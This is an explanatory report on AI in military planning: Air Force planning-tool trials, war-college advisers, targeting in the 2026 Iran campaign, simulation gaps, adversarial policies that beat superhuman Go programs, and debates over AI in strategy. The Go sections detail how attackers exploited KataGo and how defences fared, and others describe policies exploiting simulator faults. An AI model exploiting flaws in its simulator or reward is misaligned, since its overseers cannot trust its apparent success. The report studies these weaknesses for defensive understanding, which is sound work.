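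The Air Force called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance" and projected that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. General Claude was more cautious, saying the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud. An officer who knows the weapon will spot this error, but may miss it when tired and faced with ten plans to read. He expected that more development time would fix such errors, since two weeks had left no room for proper checks.

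Checking the plans uses up much of the time the software saves. Suppose an officer needs one minute to check each plan. Ten machine plans then take a little over ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for three human plans that the crew checked while writing them. The software's speed advantage falls from 120 times to about 1.6 times. At a validity of 70 per cent, three of the ten plans would also be unusable. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, which would take five hours to check, so nobody would read them all.

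With that many options, the ranking matters more than the number. Collins reports that the tools ranked their options against the situation and the commander's intent, and that most of them gave reasons. The Air Force's announcement has no figure for how often the top-ranked option was valid, although a hurried crew is most likely to use that option.

### When the machines made better plans

The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the strongest result for the machines. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to write whole courses of action for problems that crossed several domains, such as protecting a drifting warship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. In the Air Force results that Henley cites in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than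 a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the comparison was hard on the humans because the organisers had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new reading and constant time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and weapons data they knew. The software received the same briefing, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative sections so that its program could read them. In a real crisis, someone would have to do that work before the one-minute timing began.

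The 97 per cent figure was also the top score in a contest, so luck may have inflated it. If seven tools each had a true validity of 85 per cent and judges graded 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 95 per cent through luck alone. The Air Force's account doesn't give the number of plans graded or the other tools' scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead would remain in a second test. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent. The result is decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat inexperienced, overloaded planners, who are common enough in war, but much weaker evidence about experienced planners doing familiar work.

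In these trials, a "valid" plan was one that judges accepted without seeing it carried out, as the officers who graded CADET's plans had done two decades earlier. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added it by hand, announcing a closed airfield or a delay. This made the third sprint a poor test of whether the tools had overcome the kind of error General Claude described.

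Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who had begun as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If the steps took equal time, doing one instantly would shorten the process by less than 8 per cent.

A follow-up in May 2026, called MASH, chained three tools. The first identified what was happening, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and the third wrote courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. This is one officer's impression, but it covers more of the job than the eight-second figure and suggests a much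 smaller gain. Chaining tools can also compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody catches mistakes between the steps, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time.

The Air Force was still analysing the MASH data when DefenseScoop reported on it. A later sprint put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* says the experiment's organisers want successful tools to move to classified networks, where crews could try them with their usual data.

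### Advisers in war-college exercises

The Army War College has tested advisers on more senior officers but measured far less. Its online journal, War Room (2024), describes an adviser called AIeSA that took part in a wargame with 23 two-star generals, who had to allocate resources during a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. A participant asked how long a mechanised battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective with no more than 20 metres between vehicles. AIeSA answered about six hours and suggested ways to ease the move. A Marine officer then proposed a change to the plan.

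The account treats this as a success but never says whether six hours was right. The spacing barely affects the answer, because a hundred vehicles 20 metres apart form a column under three kilometres long, which passes any point in about six minutes at 30 km/h. The answer depends almost entirely on the distance, the speed and the state of the road, none of which the account gives. No group of generals played the same game without the adviser. William Barry, one of the article's two authors, had spent ten years developing the adviser.

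Barry also brought AIeSA into a seminar for 41 hours. When asked for the three main points of one lesson, it answered within seconds, but the instructor noticed that it had missed two principles and that another needed clarifying. The article describes this as a benefit because the gaps led to a better discussion. That view is fair for a classroom, where an expert has time to look for what is missing.

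Barry's co-author, Lieutenant Colonel Blair Wilcox, and Chase Metcalf later described worse results. In a game at the college on 18 July 2025, one team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged its use at first. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan, which looked sound but ignored the limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw half an hour into play. One member still deferred to the software, saying "The machine said it was okay", and Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

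In an exercise earlier that month, Army strategists in training wrote a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The facilitator remarked that none of the students had considered Taiwan, and Donovan had not raised it either. The exercise is weak evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's broad conclusion that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent, because the scenario never mentioned Taiwan and the students missed it too. But Donovan did fail to point out something its users had overlooked, and catching such omissions is one of the things a commander would most want from an adviser. GPT-4o was already an old model then, and newer ones may do better.

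Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but it is a useful addition to the DASH figures because it shows what a team did after receiving a bad plan. A team that builds on such a plan before checking it can lose half an hour, even if the plan arrived in seconds.

### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

US forces have used AI on a large scale in the campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Stanley told Congress on 14 May that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had helped US forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". That is an average of more than 170 a day over the 75 days from the first strikes to his testimony.

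Stanley said that the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The figures probably describe different stages, since software can match an aircraft to a target in seconds but coordinating many strikes takes longer. He did not define either measure or give an error rate. His office is responsible for Maven and he was seeking Congress's support to expand such systems, so his figures are best read as the Pentagon's own claims about speed.

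The military used Anthropic's model Claude inside Maven during the campaign. According to the CBS News source, it was used mainly for work on intelligence reports, and no public evidence shows that it chose targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, said another tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a military effort to get advice still faster, and continuing concerns about who controls software that acts with less supervision.

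It is not publicly known whether software proposed the school in Minab as a target, moved it up a list, or only displayed a record that people had already selected before the strike. The outdated record that listed the site as a naval facility is well reported. Unnamed sources say that warnings were ignored. If so, some of the software may have worked as intended. System logs could settle much of this by showing what the software recommended, which warnings appeared and who saw them. They would be less help in judging whether the pace of the first day left officers enough time to act on a warning.

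The faster a command strikes, the more people it needs to check that its target records are accurate. If 1 per cent of 13,000 records were wrong, 130 strikes would hit the wrong thing, however well the software ranked weapons. If a proper check took an analyst one hour, checking 170 targets a day would take about 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A large command can find that many, but only if someone decides that checking old records matters as much as finding new targets.

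None of this is evidence for or against reinforcement-learning planners, because no public account describes one being used in the Iran campaign. The known parts of Maven recognise objects, process text and rank weapons against targets. A planner trained in simulated war could fail because of flaws in its simulator or its reward, and the campaign tested neither. However, if the Pentagon connected such a planner to the same database, the planner would also act as if there were a naval facility in Minab.

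## When the real war differs from the simulation

The success rates a planner shows a commander come from its simulator. The difference between that simulator and the real war, called the simulation gap, can make a learned policy fail. Part of the gap exists from the first day, because the simulator's builders guessed wrong or left something out. The rest develops during the war, as the enemy changes its weapons and learns how the other side plans.

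### Errors that are there from the start

Weapon effects are an obvious source of error. Goecks and colleagues explain that a unit in the StarCraft II version of Tiger Claw usually had only one weapon, although a real company carries several. The designers also chose the damage figures to balance the fight, so they partly decided how hard the battle would be. A win rate in the simulation therefore predicts little about a real battle.

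Human behaviour is harder to model. Blue's units in that version attacked or defended themselves only when the policy ordered them to, whereas real soldiers return fire without waiting for orders. In some experiments Red made an all-out attack, which the game's map editor calls "suicide". An enemy like this never panics, withdraws or improvises, so a policy trained against it can't learn that a surrounded company might surrender.

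Scoring rules can also be unrealistic. In Atlatl, the simple simulator that Black and Darken used, a side holds a city after its troops leave, until an enemy unit enters. A policy can therefore keep earning points for a city it has left empty. In a real war, a few hidden fighters could retake that city.

Some situations never come up in training. A policy trained only on desert battles will still recommend an action in a flooded town, because its network turns any input into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. The basic method includes no way to signal that a situation is unfamiliar. AGAMOTTO's policy, which received only positions, would have had no information about the flood.

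### Why training finds the errors

A plan can score well because it is good or because of an error in the simulator, and training rewards both equally. In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, the policy sent armoured vehicles across impassable terrain, which a fault in the simulator allowed. A similar fault in Tiger Claw could remove the problem that the riverbed poses.

Suppose a planner uses a simulator to compare 100 plans whose true values average 50 points, with a standard deviation (a typical spread) of 10. The simulator's errors have the same spread. The top plan will then score about 85 on average but be worth only about 68. That is still well above 50, so the search has helped, but half the apparent gain is error. If the planner compares 10,000 plans, the top plan will be better, worth about 77, but its score of about 104 will overstate its value by more.

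Goecks and colleagues warn that engineers often miss such loopholes during training and find them only by inspecting the finished policy. A replay can easily reveal a tank crossing a ravine, but not a wrong number in the simulator. In OpSim, the policy learned to attack only with its tanks and infantry fighting vehicles and to keep weaker units away from the enemy. This may be sound tactics or a result of the simulator overrating armour, and the replay would look the same either way. Goecks and colleagues also suggest that engineers can use policies to find faults in the simulator and then fix them.

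### Exploitability

An enemy can also look for the policy's mistakes, and exploitability measures how much it could gain from them.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. The enemy plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. If the enemy switches to always playing scissors, the same strategy loses 1 point every round. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability averages 0 points a round whatever the enemy plays.

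In symbols,

exploitability(π) = max_σ u(σ, π) − v

where π is the policy, σ is any strategy the opponent might choose, u(σ, π) is the opponent's average score, and v is what the opponent would score if both sides played perfectly. In this game v is zero. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the enemy's original habit has 0.25, and the equal mix has 0.

Always playing paper is worthwhile only if the chance that the enemy keeps its habit is above 80 per cent. A player who is less sure can compromise by playing paper in a fifth of the rounds and the equal mix in the rest. On average, this gains 0.05 a round if the enemy keeps its habit and loses at most 0.2 a round if it doesn't. Most of the military experiments trained a policy against a scripted enemy, which is much like learning to play paper against an enemy who will always favour rock.

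Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers instead train an opponent to beat a particular policy. The opponent's gain is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a better opponent might gain more.

### The attacks on Go programs

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by self-play. It seemed hard to attack because Go programs had become so strong and because idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo.

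The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Before each move, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained again. The next attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo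 searched 10 million positions before each move, the attacker still won 72 per cent of games.

The attacker plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts also learned the ring trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

### Attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun using the first, which was to start a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions, and the researchers attacked the resulting networks. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of neural network was the cause of the weakness.

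| Defence | Games won by earlier attackers | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs in the last column searched 65,536 positions before each move. All three new attackers used variations on the ring, and people find these no harder to handle than the original. Another attacker used an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for nothing. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against a December 2023 network searching 512 positions a move, which is enough for superhuman play.

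More search helped against some attacks. One attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the nine-round defender, but only 4 per cent when the defender searched eight times as many positions. Another attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 to 27 per cent when the network did 16 times as much search, according to *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same research.

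Learning to resist a known attack took fairly little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. But in each of their tests, the attacker trained last and won a large share of the games.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both types of network and cut the ring attack's success from 70 to 24 per cent, using 24 games from the original research. That attack was an old one, and all three defences in the table also did well against old attacks, so a newly trained attacker would be a better test. KataGo's creator, David Wu, discusses rings as one of the things Go programs still struggle with in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo,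 the Limits of Go AI*.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap after studying it for months. He said he could not be confident of doing so consistently, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The newspaper describes calm, territorial play in the deciding game and does not mention a ring, so the match is better evidence that preparation helps than that KataGo has a hidden flaw.

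Shin's estimated chance of winning at the start of that game was 99 per cent, yet he had lost the first game with the same handicap. A Go program learns to make such estimates by playing against itself, so they apply to opponents who play as it does. Likewise, a planner's "90 per cent chance of success" applies to the enemy in its simulator.

### How much of this applies to war

The Go results show that a policy can be excellent on average and still lose repeatedly to an opponent who is worse at the game. A planner's high win rate therefore does not rule out a weakness that an enemy could exploit. An enemy without a better planner could win by deliberately triggering a single weakness. Fixing the first weakness found may leave close variants of it exploitable.

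The attackers could play an unlimited number of games against an exact copy of the program, which a real enemy usually could not do. An enemy army sees a few decisions, cannot tell which came from software, and loses lives when an experiment fails. Stealing the planner would remove much of this disadvantage. An enemy might also train against a similar planner of its own, although that works less reliably. The original attacker won only 2.5 per cent of games against the vision-transformer program until the researchers trained the attacker further. Human experts did better because they understood the trick and could adapt it.

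A commander can also catch the policy's mistakes before acting on its advice. KataGo made blunders that human players would avoid, so a person reviewing its moves could have stopped many of them. But the reviewer needs enough time and knowledge to spot a mistake, and mistakes are easier to spot on a Go board than in a plan with 500 actions.

War is harder than Go in other ways. KataGo trained on the exact rules of Go, so none of its failures came from a bad simulator. It was also far better than any human before the attacks began. By contrast, Black and Darken wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning in combat simulations had yet to surpass human or hand-coded players. Goecks and colleagues make more favourable claims, but these rest on small tests.

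### Why war gives little data for correction

Engineers would normally correct a simulation by comparing its predictions with real results, but wars produce few results. The historical study mentioned earlier covered only 752 battles. The StarCraft II version of Tiger Claw runs 12,800 battles a day, so it could simulate that many in under an hour and a half.

Suppose the simulator gives a type of attack an 80 per cent chance of success and the true figure is 60. Six successes in ten real attacks would be only weak evidence of the error, because a correct 80 per cent estimate would produce six or fewer about one time in eight. Detecting the error with reasonable confidence would take about 30 attacks in similar terrain and weather and with similar forces, and few campaigns contain that many.

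Nobody can rerun a battle, so the staff see only the result of the plan they chose. If an attack in the north fails, they don't learn whether one in the south would have worked. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the value of options that people chose less often, but only from records in which every option had some chance of being chosen. If a commander never attacks in the south, they can't use that commander's records to estimate how a southern attack would have gone.

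Weapon performance changes as well. Ukraine has used Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a US House subcommittee in March 2024 that the shell had at first hit its target about 70 per cent of the time. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, the rate was 6 per cent. If each shot is independent, a planner using the first figure would fire two shells for a 91 per cent chance of at least one hit. At the second figure, the same chance would take 39 shells.

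Adaptation can also make a countermeasure obsolete. Both armies later used drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot block. A planner trained before those drones appeared would overestimate how well its side's jammers work against them.

The Excalibur case also suggests that armies can get more from scarce data by correcting the simulator one part at a time. If the true hit rate were 70 per cent, the chance of at most one hit in ten shots would be about 1 in 7,000, so gunners could detect the collapse in accuracy within a day. Armies collect far more data on shells, radios and fuel than on whole plans, and engineers can use these records to correct the matching parts of the simulator. The effects of morale and surprise will remain guesswork.

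### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to vary the simulator. Engineers change weapon ranges, hit rates, weather and enemy behaviour between training battles, so the policy can't rely on any one setting. OpenAI used this method in 2018 to train a robot hand in simulation, and the hand could then turn a block in the real world. Goecks and colleagues recommend varying terrain, forces and locations for military training, but they say how much to vary them is an open question.

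Varying the simulation during training helps only with changes that somebody thought to include, and the designers have to decide how often each one occurs. For example, a plan that depends on guided shells might succeed 85 per cent of the time when the shells work and 20 per cent when the enemy jams them, while a plan without them succeeds 60 per cent of the time with or without jamming. The first plan does better if one training battle in ten includes jamming, averaging 78.5 per cent, but worse if half of them do, averaging 52.5 per cent.

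Engineers can also train a system against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did. In the nine-round Go experiment, the defender beat almost every attack it had met but remained vulnerable to new ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two refinements. MAESTRO chooses the opponent and the environment together, because an enemy may be dangerous only on certain ground. MADRID searches for situations in which a finished policy does badly, without training a new opponent, which could make it easier to collect many failures.

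Equilibrium methods are used to find the equivalent of the equal mix in rock-paper-scissors. Programs using them have beaten professional poker players, and DeepNash used one to play Stratego. Tseng and colleagues name such methods as a possible route to safer Go programs but did not test them. Ataraxos's match against a human champion is encouraging, but it lasted only 20 games, and a trained attacker would have had far more in which to find a weakness. An equilibrium also applies only to the simulated game, so a policy that nobody can exploit in the simulator may still depend on a hit rate that is wrong in the real war.

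Retraining during a campaign can respond to unforeseen changes. In the StarCraft II experiments, training took over 40 million steps at 8 million a day, or about five days. That would be fast enough for a six-week cycle like Excalibur's if someone had already noticed the change, explained it and added it to the simulator. A rushed correction can introduce new errors, and each new policy needs testing. Tseng and colleagues also suggest defences that update while an opponent searches for a weakness, but these have not been tested in Go.

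The last remedy is a warning when a situation looks unfamiliar. One common method trains several networks separately and raises an alarm when their outputs differ. Another measures how far the current input lies from the training examples. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from image recognition, where unfamiliar inputs are easier to define than in war. Suppose 1 per cent of situations are unfamiliar, and the alarm catches 90 per cent of them but also goes off in 5 per cent of familiar ones. Only about 15 per cent of the alarms will then be correct, and tired officers may start to ignore them. Networks trained in the same way may also all make the same mistake, so the alarm can miss situations like the ring attack, in which the pieces are ordinary and only their arrangement is strange.

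### Human plans fail too

Defenders of these planners can fairly reply that human plans also rest on wrong models. Russia's plan in February 2022, for example, depended on a quick Ukrainian collapse. Opponents have also always studied commanders' habits. If a planner with known flaws does better than a staff that skips war-gaming, refusing to use the planner could lead to more deaths.

People seem to correct some errors more easily than reinforcement-learning systems do. Tseng and colleagues point out that a person can quickly teach a novice how to avoid the ring attack, whereas KataGo remained vulnerable after many practice games from ring positions. An officer who hears that the enemy is jamming satellite navigation can change the fire plan that afternoon. But people are slower to give up a belief about what the enemy wants, particularly when their superiors share it.

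Different commanders have different blind spots, so an enemy who fools one division may fail against the next. If every division uses the same policy, an enemy who finds a weakness in it can exploit that weakness against all of them, although a correction would also reach them all.

A fair comparison would give human staffs and software planners the same problems, change the weapons or the enemy's behaviour without warning, and let skilled opponents study both over repeated battles. DARPA's RAID trials came closest to this, but the live opponents had no chance to train against RAID thousands of times.

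## Which command decisions suit the method, and the dispute over strategy

A reinforcement-learning planner with known flaws may be worth using for some decisions and too dangerous for others. Most people who study the subject accept its use for moving fuel. They disagree about strategy. Some officers expect software to out-think generals, while some scholars argue that no amount of data or computing power would make this possible.

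### Five tests for a decision

A credible simulator matters most. It must predict the results of the particular decision, and its predictions must have been checked against real events. A simulator that accurately predicts how long a convoy will take can still be useless for predicting whether a government will surrender.

The aim has to be something a number can measure without leaving out anything important. Delivering 200 tonnes of fuel by dawn meets this requirement, but restoring deterrence doesn't.

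The decision should come up many times in real life, because a simulator can provide millions of practice runs but only real cases show whether it is accurate. Feedback should also arrive quickly, before the enemy changes its methods and while engineers can still tell which choice caused which result.

Finally, errors have to be tolerable, which usually means that staff can notice and reverse them before they do much harm.

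Doing well on one test doesn't make up for failing another badly, so millions of practice battles can't compensate for a bad simulator. Trials could change the judgements below about each task.

| Decision | Simulator | Measurable aim | Repetitions and feedback | Cost of an error | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and routing | Good, because armies record road speeds, loads and fuel use | Yes: tonnes delivered on time, trucks lost | Daily, with results in hours | Usually a late convoy | Good |
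| Allocating interceptors to incoming missiles | Good for known missiles, poor for new ones and decoys | Mostly, once someone has ranked the places to defend | Frequent in some wars, with results in seconds | High, with no time to correct it | Good against familiar threats only |
| Air tasking (assigning aircraft to missions) | Good for flight times and fuel, weaker for enemy air defences | Partly, because a target's value depends on the campaign | Daily, though damage may take days to confirm | From a wasted flight to dead civilians | Useful for drafts that people check |
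| Finding enemy responses to a plan | Only has to be plausible | Yes: make the plan fail | Unlimited practice, and staff can judge each response at once | Low, because a false alarm only takes up staff time | Good |
| Campaign design | Poor, because morale, allies and politics matter for months | Disputed | A few per war, with results after months | Very high | Poor as a whole, though software can test parts |
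| Reading an adversary's intentions | None that reproduces a particular leader | Partly, because people can score forecasts if the truth comes out | Few comparable cases | Very high | Poor |
| Deciding whether to go to war | None | No, because people disagree about what is worth a war | Very rare, and nobody sees the alternative | Irreversible | Unsuitable |

Supply decisions pass every test, but reinforcement learning may still be the wrong tool for them. DART planned the movement of supplies in the Gulf War without reinforcement learning. When the roads and demands are known, ordinary optimisation can calculate a good schedule directly, and staff can check it more easily. Reinforcement learning becomes more useful when each decision changes the options available later and outcomes depend heavily on chance.

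Allocating interceptors is a decision of that kind. Suppose a battery has four interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of stopping a missile, and two missiles are approaching. Firing two interceptors at each missile lets through 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18 missiles on average. Firing one at each lets through 0.6 but saves two interceptors in case a second pair of missiles follows. If q is the chance of a second pair, the average number of missiles that get through is

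0.18 + 2q if the battery fires all four now

0.6 + 0.6q if it keeps two back

The two are equal when q is 0.3, so the battery should keep two back if a second pair is more likely than that. Test records can provide the hit rate but not q, which depends on how many missiles the enemy has left and what it plans to do with them. Even this fast, well-defined decision therefore requires someone to judge the enemy's intentions.

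*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts an older objection to automated missile defence. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. He argued that fire-control software has to make assumptions about weapons and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system realistically before its first use. Armed forces normally repair such software in the field, and have flown programmers to ships by helicopter to do it, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. The objection is weaker for a battery that meets the same type of drone every week, because its engineers can learn from each attack, though it still applies on the first night of a war.

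Using the software to look for enemy responses is safer because it doesn't have to be right every time. If nine out of ten simulated counterattacks rely on quirks of the simulator, officers can discard those and prepare for the tenth. But they may wrongly treat a plan as safe because the software found no way to beat it.

### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use economics to reach a similar ranking. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as where a column will be in an hour. Judgement means deciding what each outcome is worth, which includes choosing the reward weights.

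Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, so armed forces that adopt it will need better data and more human judgement, which are used alongside prediction. In the same way, when the price of a product falls, demand grows for whatever people use with it, as when cheaper bread sells more butter.

"Prediction and Judgment" (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that whether a machine can take over a task depends on how much good data there is and how hard the judgement is. Logistics and administration have plenty of data and clear goals, so machines can do much of the work. Where goals are clear but data is poor, automation is risky, because a weapon with precise instructions may still fire at the wrong people. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but need difficult judgements, which suits people and machines working together. Strategy and command combine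 poor data with difficult judgements, so people keep the advantage there.

The argument also has consequences for how armies organise themselves. If a commander can specify in advance what to do in every case, software lets headquarters take more control. If not, each new prediction requires another judgement, and junior officers will have to make many of them. An enemy will then have reason to attack the judgement as well as the data, for instance by dividing an alliance over what the war is for. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that wars fought with AI will involve much friction and controversy. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* applies the argument to Ukraine, where efficient resupply could not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined resistance.

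Reinforcement-learning programs can learn games such as Stratego without human records, but a simulator of war needs data. For example, someone has to know how often a guided shell hits when the enemy is jamming it, because a planning program can't find that out by practising against itself.

The Air Force's DASH experiments fit the argument well, because some tools produced far more options than officers had time to judge. The foreword to *Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026), which carries a note that AI helped to write it, likewise warns against "replacing military judgment with faster computation".

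But armies may not supply more judgement just because they need it. If the unnamed sources on the Minab strike are right, commanders had warnings about outdated records and went ahead anyway. The National Interest also expects AI to bring delay and confusion instead of speed. The Iran campaign is some evidence against this, if the Pentagon's claims about its targeting speed are right, but striking targets quickly doesn't necessarily end a war sooner.

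### Does command need a different kind of reasoning?

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that machine learning is of limited use in command at both the tactical and strategic levels. They argue that more data or computing power cannot fix this, because command needs a type of reasoning that machine learning doesn't perform.

Their argument depends on the difference between induction and abduction. Induction generalises from experience. If enemy guns fell silent before a retreat in eight of the last ten cases, an officer reasoning by induction would conclude that silence today probably means a retreat. TechTalks' *Abductive inference* describes machine-learning programs as engines of induction. Abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, means inferring the best explanation for a set of observations. An officer who also notices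 that the enemy has just repaired a bridge leading forward may conclude that the guns are moving up for an attack, even if no earlier case looked like this one.

Induction can produce badly wrong answers when the data omits what matters. Gallitelli retells an apocryphal story in which officials fed data on the Vietnam War into a computer and asked when they would win. The computer calculated all weekend and printed "You won in 1965."

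A planner that searches before each decision may not be using only induction. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, judges positions by generalising from past games, which is induction. Working out what each move would lead to is deduction, because the rules and the assumed position guarantee the conclusions. Its guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces resemble abduction, although all the candidate explanations come from a fixed set.

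The fixed set is a serious limitation in war. Suppose fusion software allows two explanations for an enemy unit's behaviour, with a 60 per cent chance that it is preparing to attack and a 40 per cent chance that it is preparing to withdraw. A drone then films soldiers disarming their own officers. The software puts the chance of seeing this at 1 in 1,000 before an attack and 2 in 1,000 before a withdrawal, so it raises the probability of a withdrawal to 57 per cent. The real explanation is a mutiny, but nobody included mutiny in the model, so its probability started at zero and, under Bayes' rule, no report can raise it.

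Software could detect that something was wrong and alert an officer, because the scene had only a 0.14 per cent chance of occurring under the software's two explanations combined. But an alert doesn't produce the missing explanation, and this part of Hunter and Bowen's argument remains strong when applied to reinforcement-learning planners.

This argument is less convincing against language models, which have improved a great deal since 2023. A language model given a description of the drone film could easily suggest a mutiny as the explanation, because it doesn't choose from a fixed list. The commander would then have the explanation that the planner lacked, even if one could call this induction from text.

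Choosing the right explanation is harder. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat, and Claude inferred that its opponent's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Claude's explanation was sensible but wrong, a mistake human leaders also make.

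Hunter and Bowen regard undecidability as the biggest obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to run any computation, so no program can always work out who will win. War is at least as complicated, but commanders don't need a method that is right in every case. Nobody has solved Go, yet programs beat the best players most of the time. People can't solve undecidable problems in general either, so undecidability gives them no advantage over programs.

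### An enemy who reacts

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, bases his objection on how people make sense of a situation. The US Air Force strategist John Boyd described decisions as a loop in which people observe, orient, decide and act. Military writers often use the loop to argue for speed, but Johnson thinks they neglect orientation, which is how culture, experience and changing circumstances shape what commanders notice and how they interpret it.

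Johnson also draws on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who wrote that in war "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts". Each side changes its behaviour in response to the other, so past patterns are a poor guide. Johnson concludes that AI can't reliably help people understand the strategic environment, let alone replace them.

Self-play partly prepares a reinforcement-learning policy for an enemy who reacts, because it trains the policy against an opponent that adapts, though the policy may still be highly exploitable. It doesn't prepare the policy for an opponent who changes what the contest is about, unless the designers included such changes in the simulation. For example, a losing army may stop defending its cities and start a guerrilla war, or its government may try to split the attacker's alliance.

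Boyd's idea of orientation applies more directly. Only retraining can change how a finished policy interprets reports. A good officer can start to see the situation differently within minutes, but many officers fail to, so people have this advantage only some of the time.

Johnson also argues that keeping AI at the tactical level won't contain its strategic effects, which is a reason not to read the rows of the suitability table separately. An air-tasking tool could do its job well by recommending the destruction of a group of radars to protect friendly aircraft. But if the enemy also relied on those radars to detect a nuclear attack, its leaders could think one was about to begin. Somebody who understands the politics therefore has to review even routine target lists, or set limits on them in advance.

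### The optimists' case

Optimists reply that human strategy isn't good enough to serve as the standard. In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, expect that in some complex fields advanced AI will form far better strategic judgements than people do. They argue that software can find patterns in more data than any staff could read, and that self-play lets it explore strategies without copying human habits. AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go within hours and found unorthodox ways to play.

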